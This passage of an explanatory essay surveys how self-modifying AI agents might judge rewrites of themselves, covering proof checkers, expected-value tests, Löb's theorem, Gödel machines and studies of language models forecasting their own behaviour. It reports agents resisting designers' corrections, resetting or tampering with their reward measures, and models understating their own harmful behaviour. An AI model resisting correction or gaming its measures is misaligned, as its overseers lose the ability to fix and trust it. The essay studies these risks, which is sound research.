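According to *QED at Large*, Pollack divided the question of whether to believe a machine-checked proof into two parts. A small checker can settle the formal question of whether the proof follows the rules of the logic, but no checker can settle the informal question of whether the theorem means what people take it to mean. Klein and colleagues accept that their proof does not show that seL4's specification describes what users expect. They argue that people are more likely to notice mistakes in the specification than in the C code because, when both are written in the same notation, the specification is a third of the length and uses simpler concepts.

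A proof about a running program also depends on a description of the hardware. The seL4 proofs no longer require trust in the compiler on some processors, but they still assume that the handwritten assembly code and the code that manages the processor's caches are correct. According to Trustworthy Systems, they also assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it runs within its operating conditions. Such assumptions can fail. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row. The firm's planner might therefore alter the outer routine without writing to it, and a proof that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it would not rule this out.

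Finally, people have to trust the proof checker and the logic it implements. An error in either is serious because anyone who can derive one contradiction can prove anything. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how this happened in Lean. By Lean's logical definition, taking a one-byte piece of a text at an extremely distant position gives an empty text, but Lean's compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used both results to prove that an empty text was not empty, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines.

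The false proof used a command that accepts the results of compiled code, so trusting the proof meant trusting the compiler too. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, was not at fault. Lean shows this dependence when a user lists the axioms a proof uses, and Serbanuta and colleagues rejected any proof that had it. Trail of Bits also recommends further work on alternative kernels. If two independently written checkers accept a proof, the theorem can be false only if both checkers are wrong about it or the logic itself is inconsistent.

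## Judging a change whose effects are uncertain

Proofs work best for rewrites that leave a program's answers unchanged, or that change them in a way someone can specify exactly. An agent offered a new planning method may have good reason to expect better plans but be unable to prove it will get them. People who think probabilities are enough say the agent can still judge the change by its expected value.

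Suppose an agent's prospects have a value of 100 if it changes nothing. A proposed rewrite would raise that value to 120 with probability 0.8, and would otherwise ruin the agent and leave 0. The expected value of accepting is 0.8 × 120 = 96, which is less than 100, so the agent refuses. If the rewrite is good with probability p, the expected value of accepting is 120p, which is more than 100 only if p is above 5/6.

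Suppose the agent can first apply a test that flags 90% of ruinous rewrites and never flags a good one. The rewrite passes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it passes, the probability that it is good rises to 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976, well above 5/6. The agent should test the rewrite and accept it if it passes. This policy gives 120 with probability 0.8, 100 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.02, so its expected value is 114.

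The agent has judged the rewrite without knowing what it will do. It would learn more by installing the rewrite, but it has to choose before then, and installing the rewrite untested is worth 18 less than testing it first.

The policy also tolerates fairly large errors in either estimate alone. With this test, the policy is worth 90 + 30p, which is more than the 100 from refusing whenever p is above 1/3. If p really is 0.8, the policy beats refusing as long as the test catches more than 20% of ruinous rewrites. But errors in both estimates can add up. If p is 0.6 and the test catches only half of the ruinous rewrites, the policy is worth 92, and the agent would do better to refuse.

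### Whose values and whose actions

The calculation works only if the agent rates the outcomes by its present values and correctly expects its successor's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues, who hold that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent does both, prove results about three kinds of agent. In their model, an action a may install a new policy π′ or a new utility function. A "realistic" agent gives the action the score

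Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π′)].

Here h is the history so far, h′ is the history after the action and the world's response, and u is the agent's present utility function, which gives each step a value from 0 to 1. V is the value, still measured by u, of letting π′ choose from then on. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count for less.

An "ignorant" agent uses the same formula but replaces π′ with its current policy, so it is indifferent to which policy the action installs.

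A "hedonistic" agent scores h′ by the utility function it will have after the change, so its best option is to reset its utility to a constant 1, as in the chess-playing example. In the numerical example, it would accept a ruinous rewrite that also changed its utility function to rate the outcome highly.

The realistic agent avoids both faults. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function in every situation the agent actually reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as installing a faster routine that chooses the same actions.

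The "only if" half of their conclusion needs a narrow reading, because the theorems show only that an ignorant agent's way of scoring actions doesn't protect it from harmful modifications. The agent might still avoid harm by never modifying itself or by happening to pick only good modifications. The positive result also doesn't cover every kind of cheating. A realistic chess agent would refuse to rewrite its utility function, but it might still tamper with the program that reports whether it has won.

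### When the agent is only nearly right

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if it only comes close. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if its choice is worth at most ε less than the best available one. If such an agent can modify itself, the policy it follows at step t may be worse than its original policy by, on average, as much as

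min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most utility any agent could collect from that step on, so the loss can grow exponentially until all of that utility is lost.

Because the agent discounts future rewards, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at step 1. The agent can therefore install a policy that will behave terribly in the distant future and still be within ε of the best choice today. Suppose γ is 0.99, so that the most it could collect is 100, and ε is 0.01. The possible loss is about 0.03 at step 101, 1.5 at step 501, and the full 100 from step 918 on. An agent that could not modify itself and stayed within 0.01 of the best choice in every situation would never lose more than 0.01.

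Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that always choose the action they judge best but have a slightly wrong utility function, belief about the world, or discount factor. These agents' losses don't grow with time, because any successor they choose must be at least as good by the same slightly mistaken standards.

These losses can still be large. With γ at 0.99, a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.001 at every step costs at most 0.2 out of 100. For beliefs, if the probabilities the agent assigns to its next observation are off by up to ε, the bound is

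2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

When ε is 0.001, this is about 18, and Tětek and colleagues show that the true worst case is at least half their bound.

The result describes the worst case and does not imply that a typical agent would decay like this. It assumes that the agent can install any policy at any time, that nobody outside corrects it, and that its errors have a fixed upper limit. An agent that really cares less about the future loses at most ε by its own measure. The result should worry designers who care about the long run and added discounting only to make planning manageable, which is probably the usual reason for adding it.

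Neither model covers an agent that misjudges what a rewrite will do, although the 0.8 in the numerical example represents that uncertainty. Everitt and colleagues suggest extending their model to an agent that has to learn what modifications do.

### Learning from past changes

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, describes an agent that learns in this way. He points out that an agent cannot use its limited resources to compute what it would compute with greater ones, and that the world will not wait while it tries. It can, however, look at how well things went after its earlier actions. If uⱼ is the utility it received at step j and the present step is t, it gives step i the value

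vᵢ = (uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(t−i)uₜ)/(1 − γ^(t−i+1)).

The division scales the value of a short record up to what it would be if the record continued indefinitely. The agent adds these values to its record of actions and observations and looks for the program that best explains the whole record, preferring short programs. It then uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action, including actions that would give it more memory or a faster processor.

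As an example, Hibbard cites Ferreira, who found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. A programmer can use the relationship to estimate how well a deeper-searching version would play before building it. Hibbard's agent could also learn from improvements it sees other agents make.

The method extrapolates from earlier rewrites, so it is weak when a new rewrite is unlike any of them and there is no record to learn from. The formula also overrates recent changes that start well and fail later. A change made one step ago has only one or two utilities behind it, and the division amounts to assuming that they will last forever. Hibbard accepts that such an agent offers statistical confidence, not proof. He thinks practical AI will have to rely on statistical learning anyway, so people may have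 to address safety statistically too.

### Language models predicting themselves

An agent might have a better source of probabilities than its track record if it could look inside itself and report what it would do. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models that are now several generations old. The researchers asked questions such as what the second character of a model's answer to a prompt would be, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking option, then ran the model on the prompt to check.

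Before fine-tuning (further training), the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%. When they trained GPT-4o to predict Llama in the same way, it reached only 31.8%, although it was the more capable model. The researchers took this as evidence that a model has some access to itself that other models lack. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) suggests that one model may instead predict itself better because the two differ in their training data or in how they learn, which would not require introspection.

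In the experiment closest to self-modification, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so its predictions had partly kept up with the change.

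But the change had already happened by then, so the experiment did not test whether the earlier model could have foreseen it, as an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself would need to do. The ability was also limited to short answers and disappeared when the model had to predict something about a longer text, such as a film review.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested behaviour that people have more reason to care about, such as lying under pressure or dropping a correct answer when a user objects. They asked twelve models how often they would do such things and compared the answers with measured rates. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves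 gave 0.28. The average behaviour of other models predicted a model's rates much better, with a correlation of 0.53.

Models also understated harmful behaviour when describing themselves, compared with what they said about AI agents in general. An agent with this bias would underestimate the risks that matter most. Fine-tuning a model on its own record helped it predict the behaviour it had practised on, but Blandfort and Pawar found that the training also changed that behaviour, so the model's predictions partly described how it behaved before the training.

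### Forecasting what training will do

Modifying a language model usually means training it further, and several groups have recently tested whether anyone can predict the effects beforehand. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compiled more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception. They scored the forecasts partly by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not; guessing gives 0.5.

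Models forecasting the effects of their own training scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. The best frontier model that read only the question and a sample of the data scored 0.653. The self-forecasting models were weaker than the frontier models, so Chen and colleagues caution that their low score may reflect a general lack of skill rather than a particular difficulty in predicting themselves.

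Their own forecaster reached 0.801. An AI auditor first examines the dataset and rates how consistently it pushes a model towards a given misbehaviour, and how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour appeared after earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it. The researchers fitted the formula to results from weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets that were not part of the fitting. In effect, they were learning from the record of past changes, as Hibbard proposed, though the record came from other models.

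An agent that calculates expected values needs accurate probabilities, not just a good ranking. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four pieces of information as their own forecaster, it ranked cases almost as well, at 0.785. But its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for their forecaster. Answering "22%" every time would have scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 0.17, because the misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases.

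The forecasts concerned misbehaviour that somebody had named in advance, measured by multiple-choice questions after training on only 1,000 examples. Side effects that nobody has thought of are harder to forecast. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 datasets, produced by automated search, that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. One contains everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism by apologising repeatedly.

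Machine-learning researchers looked at 64 of these datasets and predicted which of eight behaviours each would cause. They named a behaviour that the dataset did cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was an effect of 67% of the datasets. In 57% of trials, it named the behaviour that the search had aimed for, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing.

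Ye and colleagues selected these datasets partly because they were hard to predict, so we can't infer much from the results about how often ordinary training goes wrong. But the results suggest that reading the data is a weak safeguard if a person or a search process has chosen data that looks harmless. Some of the side effects did not appear when the researchers repeated the training. In those cases the same change can have different effects, so the most anyone could know in advance is how probable each effect is.

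One can examine the model's internal activity as well as the data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports a method that does this to predict unintended behaviour before training. On one model, it took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for the training. It correctly predicted the direction of the changes but could badly understate their size. In one case it predicted that a behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, but after training it appeared 63.4% of the time. If the agent in the numerical example understated the risk of ruin in the same proportion, it would estimate a 20% risk as about 7%. It would then value the untested rewrite at 111 and accept it.

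A cautious agent could also start the training and stop if the early signs are bad. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasters the first 20% of real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. A score of 0 meant the forecast was no better than assuming the last measurement would stay the same, and 1 meant it was perfect. The best language models scored 0.66 on smooth error curves but only 0.43 on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, and no method reliably recognised runs that would later fail. Showing the forecasters related runs cut their error on the smooth curves by 39%, which again suggests that records of similar changes are the most useful evidence. But these forecasts covered only training measurements, and a run with an excellent curve may still produce a model that misbehaves.

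### Where expected value can mislead

An agent's errors of judgement are more dangerous when it searches through many proposals. Suppose its current program is worth 100, and it considers ten rewrites that are each worth 90. Its estimates are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 70 to 110, so they are right on average. A given estimate has only a 1/4 chance of being above 100, but the chance that at least one of the ten is above 100 is about 94%. If the agent accepts the rewrite with the highest estimate whenever that estimate is above 100, it therefore has about a 94% chance of making itself worse. It should lower the highest estimate before deciding, which requires knowing how large its errors tend to be.

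Irreversible ruin raises a different problem, even if every probability is correct. Suppose the agent receives a long series of proposals like the one in the numerical example, with the same test available each time. Each good rewrite adds 20 to the value of the agent's prospects. If that value is now V, testing and then accepting gives an average of 0.98V + 16, which is more than V as long as V is below 800. An agent that starts at 100 will therefore keep going until 35 good rewrites have brought it to 800. Its chance of getting that far without accepting a ruinous rewrite is about 42%.

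So an agent that reasons perfectly by expected value takes a 58% risk of destroying itself, because a 42% chance of 800 is worth about 337, more than three times what it started with. If each good rewrite multiplied its prospects by 1.2 instead, it would never have a reason to stop, and ruin would be certain in the long run. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to give the agent a different rule, such as Scrivens's requirement that the probabilities of accepting an unsafe change have a finite sum, which a constant 2% risk per proposal violates.

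Being able to undo a change helps a great deal. If someone could restore the old version after a bad rewrite with a total loss of 10, the bad outcome in the original example would be worth 90 instead of 0. Accepting without any test would then be worth 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 90 = 114, the same as testing first. But the successor may not notice that anything is wrong, and if the rewrite altered its values, it may not want the old version back, so someone else has to keep the copy and be able to restore it.

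A realistic agent could object to that arrangement too. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent's original utility function is wrong, the agent will resist its designers' corrections, because they make things worse by its present values. Suppose a firm tells its ordering agent to minimise costs, then realises that it also cares about quality. The agent correctly predicts that the new version will spend more, and refuses the change. For similar reasons, an agent that is supposed to learn its values over time may prefer to stop learning, and one that occasionally tries unfamiliar actions to learn about the world may remove that habit because it lowers the expected score.

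More accurate predictions would not change the ordering agent's answer. The agent might accept the correction if it were unsure of its own values and treated the firm's request as evidence about them, much as Pettigrew's chooser spreads her confidence over several utility functions. It would then need a rule for how much weight to give that evidence, and the firm would have to get the rule right before the agent started using it to judge changes.

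## Approving a successor by proof

Even a small risk at each rewrite adds up over a long series, so some designers want an agent to change itself only when it can prove that the change is good. The agent usually has to prove something about the results of its successor's decisions without predicting each decision, because an agent that could work out every decision of a cleverer successor would not need the successor.

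### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

Someone who plays chess badly cannot guess Garry Kasparov's next move or an ordinary grandmaster's. For either player, she would predict the move that looks best to her. Yet if the two play each other, she confidently expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would refute her prediction. It rests on her beliefs that both players want to win and that Kasparov is better at it. Such predictions can also be made about things that aren't intelligent. Somebody who sets a thermostat to 20°C can say how warm the room will be next week without knowing when the heating will come on.

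*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, applies the idea to an agent's later self. An agent should be able to trust that its future self will use its intelligence to pursue the agent's goals, without predicting exactly what that self will do. Researchers call this Vingean reflection.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also defend the self-prediction argument, object in *Pessimism about AI Safety* that knowing a system's goals is no substitute for predicting what it will do. They accept that nobody needs to predict every output. People who can't predict the next move of the Go program AlphaGo can still expect it to get closer to winning. But they think anyone who claims to know a system's goals has already made the prediction that matters. If a goal is only a summary of how the system tends to behave, people have to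 know how it behaves before they can know its goal. If the system acquired its goal in training, they can't be sure which goal it acquired. For example, a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze might start painting the floor red as soon as it gets some paint. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that a known goal built into the code would solve the problem, but they see no prospect of this, because the most promising systems are trained.

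The objection is strong against trained systems, but those who raise it concede too much about programs whose goals are in their code, because a goal alone predicts very little. An ordinary grandmaster wants to win as much as Kasparov does, but doesn't play as well. To approve a successor, an agent has to establish that the successor will pursue the right goal and that it will reason correctly about how to achieve it. The second part is very hard to prove.

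### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the best-known design for an agent that changes itself only after a proof. The machine starts with one program that deals with the world, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, the known properties of its environment, and its utility function u, which might be the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

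The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what is currently in the machine's memory, so an invalid step can never get in. Schmidhuber allows them to record memory because the fastest way to learn a program's output is sometimes to run it. Each proof-writing program may also propose a rewrite. The machine makes the rewrite once it has a proof that, for some time t that has not yet passed,

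u(switch at t) > u(do not switch at t).

If the machine does not switch, its present code keeps running and searching for other rewrites. Switching can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine only has to prove which utility is greater, without calculating either. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and take only a moment to install. It may be easy to prove that this is worth doing, whatever the size of the gain.

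Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The value of not switching includes the value of every rewrite that the present searcher might find later, so a proof that switching is better also proves that it is better than waiting.

Schmidhuber's claim of global optimality is weaker than it sounds. Suppose carrying on unchanged is worth 100, one rewrite is worth 101, and another is worth 200, but the searcher would not find a proof about the better rewrite within the machine's lifetime. Switching to the rewrite worth 101 is then globally optimal in his sense. He acknowledges that the claim is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the machine's resources and its initial searcher.

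He also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is not enough because consistent axioms can be false. If they imply that a certain lever always gives a reward when it never does, the machine may prove that it should stop everything else and press the lever.

The initial searcher divides its time among the proof-writing programs according to a probability P(w) that it assigns to each program w in advance. If w finds a proof in f steps, the searcher needs at most about f/P(w) steps. Schmidhuber calls this an optimal order of complexity, because the factor 1/P(w) stays the same however hard the problem is. But if there are ten possible instructions and w is 20 instructions long, P(w) is 10⁻²⁰ and the factor is 10²⁰. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the initial searcher had found the proof needed to approve the replacement.

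The machine also has to pass up good rewrites that it cannot prove useful. Moser and colleagues show that any gate that requires a proof misses infinitely many true improvements, even with unlimited time to search for proofs. A program could list every change that such a gate would accept by generating all possible proofs in turn. But in their simplest model, where an agent scores 1 if it halts and returns 1 and otherwise scores 0, no program can list all the true improvements, even with a finite number of exceptions added by hand. Such a program would have to identify every agent that scores 0, including all those that run forever.

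In this model, however, the gate misses an improvement only when the present agent scores 0 and the proof system can't prove it. If the agent can prove that it scores 0, it can approve any real improvement, because a record of the candidate halting and returning 1 is a proof that the candidate scores 1. With a more demanding score, such as giving the right answer to every input, the gate can also miss an improvement because the proof system can't prove that the new program achieves it.

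Schmidhuber is not troubled by these losses, since he thinks humans could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. But an agent that accepted any change that was probably an improvement could make many changes that a Gödel machine has to reject. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, relies on trials instead of proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber points out that a proof in favour of a rewrite also covers all the later rewrites that it leads to. This is attractive, but it makes the proof much harder to find. If the successor will also change itself based on proofs, the machine has to show that those changes will be good before anyone has seen the proofs. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why the machine can't do this by arguing that the successor will make only changes it has proved useful, and that whatever the successor proves is true.

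Let S be a system of axioms and rules that a program can list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □A for "S proves A". Since proofs can be coded as numbers, □A is itself a statement that S can reason about. Löb's theorem is:

If S proves □A → A, then S proves A.

The statement □A → A means that if S proves A, then A is true. By Löb's theorem, even a reliable system can prove this statement only when it can also prove A itself. Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency is the special case in which A is "0 = 1".

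The proof uses a sentence L that means "if S proves L, then A". (Gödel showed how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way.) Suppose that S proves □A → A. Then one can reason within S as follows:

1. Assume that S proves L. Then S proves "if S proves L, then A", because that is what L means.
2. S can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Together with step 1, this means that S proves A.
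3. By the supposition that □A → A, A is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S proves L, then A. But this is L itself, so S has now proved L.
5. S can confirm that it has proved L, and A follows by step 4.

Now suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and also uses S, but finds proofs faster. The agent can easily prove that if the successor takes an action b, then S proves that b is safe. To conclude that b really is safe, it also needs

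□(b is safe) → b is safe.

The agent doesn't know which actions the successor will take, so it needs this for every possible b. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove each action safe, including the ones the agent is supposed to avoid. If S is sound, it doesn't prove those actions safe, so the agent cannot approve the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

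The essay *Working through a small tiling result* shows with a toy example that the obstacle can even stop an agent from approving an exact copy of itself. Somebody either offers a program some chocolate or shows it the code of a possible successor. A program is good if it accepts the chocolate and every successor in any chain that starts from it also accepts chocolate. A natural design is to accept the chocolate, and to accept a successor if S proves that it is good.

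Anyone who trusts S can see that this program is good, but S cannot prove it. To prove that its copy is good, the program would have to prove that every successor the copy accepts is good, which means proving that every program S proves good really is good. S can prove from the code of a program that refuses chocolate that the program is not good. If S could prove that every program it proves good really is good, it could also prove that it never proves this program good, and so that there is at least one statement it cannot prove. An inconsistent system proves everything, so S would have proved its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do. The program therefore has to turn down its own copy.

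The trouble also arises outside formal proofs about programs. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers often model an agent that draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, knows that it knows those conclusions, and knows everything its logic proves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these assumptions lead to Löb's theorem once the agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves. Most of these models also assume that whatever the agent knows is true, which leads to a contradiction. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid it.

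### Giving successors a weaker system

An agent can prove that a proof system is sound if the agent's own system is stronger. Let S₁ be S plus the principle that whatever S proves is true, let S₂ be S₁ plus the same principle about S₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in S₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in S₉, which can approve one that reasons in S₈. The tenth successor reasons in plain S and cannot approve another agent that reasons in S. A higher starting number only postpones this. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it, even though self-modification is meant to improve the agent.

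Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave an infinite sequence of systems in which each one can prove that the next is sound, but each is still weaker than the one before. *Embedded Agency* adds that the results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as one that seeks a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

*Embedded Agency* warns that agents with a built-in rule that their later selves are trustworthy, instead of a proof, tend to be unsound and may put things off forever. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point but has no deadline. Each day it reasons that its later self will make sure somebody presses the button, so it can do something else first, and it never presses it.

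People can get a similar result by accepting stronger axioms at the outset. In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light, a proof checker with a core of about 400 lines, to verify a detailed model of that core. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom asserting that a very large set exists. The verification is useful evidence because it would probably have exposed a mistake in the core. But it is less useful to someone who doubts the added axiom, and a checker that routinely used the stronger axioms would need still stronger ones for its own verification.

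### Acting on something less than truth

The chocolate program can accept its copy if its designer changes what "good" means. *Working through a small tiling result* describes a solution in which a program is good if it accepts the chocolate and if, for each successor it accepts, S has a proof that this particular successor is good in the same sense. S can immediately prove that the copy is good, because the copy accepts a successor only if such a proof exists. The agent now has to show only that its future proofs will exist, not that they will be right.

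However, the new definition guarantees an endless supply of chocolate only if S is sound, and the agent still can't prove that. The repair is also fragile, because the program rejects a successor that accepts others after proving that a proof of their goodness exists, without finding that proof. Someone who trusts S would consider either kind of evidence equally good.

Weaver (2013) develops a more general method in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*. He imagines a machine M that may perform an action once it has proved a statement A. M builds an assistant to search for proofs, and the assistant reports that it has proved A in S. M can't conclude from this that A is true, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. M has the same difficulty with its own reasoning if it proves that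 a proof of A exists but that proof is too long to write out.

A designer could solve both problems by also letting M act when it proves "S proves A". But M might prove only "either A is true or S proves A". Proving either part alone would permit the action, but M may not have proved either one, so it still cannot act.

Weaver adds the notion of assertibility to S. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. M can infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. The new system proves that all its theorems are assertible. This solves the problem with the two alternatives, because A is assertible whether it is true or S proves it. M can therefore act whenever it proves that A is assertible.

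Weaver also proves that this would not mislead M about arithmetic. If S is sound, the new system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible, or that it is assertible that the statement is assertible, and so on for any number of repetitions. The repetitions matter for successors because, if M's assistant reports a proof that A is assertible, M can conclude only that it is assertible that A is assertible. An agent at the start of a long chain of successors needs to know that accumulating these repetitions does not lead to error.

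The drawback is that M cannot infer "this action is safe" from "it is assertible that this action is safe". Whoever builds M has to decide that assertibility is a good enough reason to act, relying on a proof that assumes S is sound and that M cannot fully reproduce. M must also reason about what is assertible without assuming that every statement is either true or false, since that assumption would let it prove that a contradiction is assertible.

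### Trust without certainty

Löb's theorem applies to agents that demand proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that thinks its successor's proofs are 99.9% likely to be right has not claimed to know that they are right, so the five-step argument above fails.

Logical induction is one way to make this precise. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. In the long run, it comes to trust its later probabilities. If it learns that it will later assign a statement a probability of 90%, its current probability for that statement will be close to 90% too.

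But the result describes what happens in the limit, so it doesn't tell an agent how far to trust itself at any given time, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. A comment on *Working through a small tiling result* points out that the guarantee also permits a finite amount of bad behaviour. That may be harmless to a mathematician, who can correct a mistaken estimate later, but a single mistake could ruin an agent that rewrites itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

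Demski and colleagues instead ask when an agent would not want to modify itself. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them. Their agents are updateless, meaning they choose what they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In the simplest version, the agent uses expected utility to choose a single policy for every situation it might meet.

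Such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if the world rewards only outward behaviour. The proof compares each self-modifying policy with one that looks the same from outside. For example, instead of rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and then behave as if it had. Both policies lead to the same behaviour, so they are worth the same.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one huge calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. They therefore consider an agent that chooses one action at a time, which can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or a red button twice, without remembering its first choice, and gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press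 red, it will press red too, which gives it a reason to modify itself. To rule this out, they first assume that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent rates each action in that policy at least as highly as its own choice. They admit that the agent then trusts itself only because of an unjustified assumption that its decisions are good, and they go on to look for weaker assumptions.

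These theorems have two limitations that matter for self-improvement. First, an agent rewarded only for its outward behaviour gains nothing from code that behaves identically but uses less memory or electricity. Second, the theorem about choosing one action at a time assumes logical omniscience, according to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which tries to relax that assumption. A logically omniscient agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows, including what any program whose code it has read will return. It therefore does not face the problem that makes judging a rewrite difficult. Demski still sees "fundamental unknowns" in how one agent can trust another, according to *Abram Demski*, a description of his research for the MATS training programme.

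### When the obstacle does not arise

An agent can approve many self-modifications without trusting its own proof system in general. If it proves that a new routine always returns the same outputs as the old one, it can conclude that its successor will make the same choices it would have made, without proving that those choices are good. The chocolate program could approve its copy by this standard. It rejected the copy only because it required a proof that the copy was good, when a proof that the copy was no worse than itself would have justified the switch. The Gödel machine also compares switching with not switching, so it can accept a faster version of the same routine.

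Comparing the two agents doesn't remove the need to trust S if the successor will make different choices. A new proof searcher that tries proofs in a different order may find a proof in S that some action is safe, even though the old searcher would never have considered that action. If S is wrong about the action, the successor will do harm that the old agent would not have done.

The obstacle also doesn't arise when a short calculation can settle whether an action is permitted. For example, the firm's outer routine looks up each order on a list. An agent can prove in S that any order that passes this test is on the list, without assuming anything about what else S proves. The agent can also trust proofs up to a fixed length. By going through all possible proofs of at most a million lines, S can establish that if A has such a proof, then A is true, though for long proofs this would take far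 more time than anyone has.

The most practical solution is probably to keep a small proof checker that the agent can never rewrite. The agent takes an action only if the checker accepts a proof that the action is safe, much as the receiver of proof-carrying code checks the proof supplied with an untrusted program. As with the firm's outer routine, the agent can then replace everything else, including its proof searcher. It never has to prove that the checker's axioms are sound, because its designers vouched for them at the start.

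This arrangement also has drawbacks. The agent cannot adopt better axioms, however much it learns. It has to write out every proof in full, even when it has already proved that one exists. It also cannot prove that it is safe to build a separate agent with its own copy of the checker, because it would have to prove that whatever the checker accepts is safe, which Löb's theorem rules out. The designers could permit such copies by a special rule, but the new agent would then be allowed because of their judgement, not because of a proof.

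People who work on program analysis have doubted that the Löbian obstacle will matter in practice. They argue that an agent chooses its own rewrites, so it can choose ones that are easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, work out which groups each version of its program could lead to, and check them all. Similar methods already work on complex software. The doubters also find it odd that a machine should be stopped by something that doesn't seem to stop humans.

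Those who take the obstacle seriously answer that people avoid it only by accepting a risk that would be far too high over a million rewrites. They add that the first agent can study its immediate successor in detail, but not the millionth, which may use designs the first could not understand. The first agent therefore has to argue from general principles that each agent in the chain will build only safe successors, and Löb's theorem blocks this kind of argument.

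They are right that nobody can analyse the millionth successor line by line. But general principles need not include trust in every future proof. The firm's guarantee against forbidden orders, for example, would still hold after the planner had been replaced a million times. The obstacle is serious for an agent that has to outgrow its original checker, or whose safety depends on something that no fixed test of its actions can capture.

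## Judging a change by running a copy

If an agent cannot prove that a change is good or estimate its effects with much confidence, it can still test the change on a copy of itself. It changes the copy, gives it some work to do and scores the results. If they are bad, it can delete the copy and carry on.

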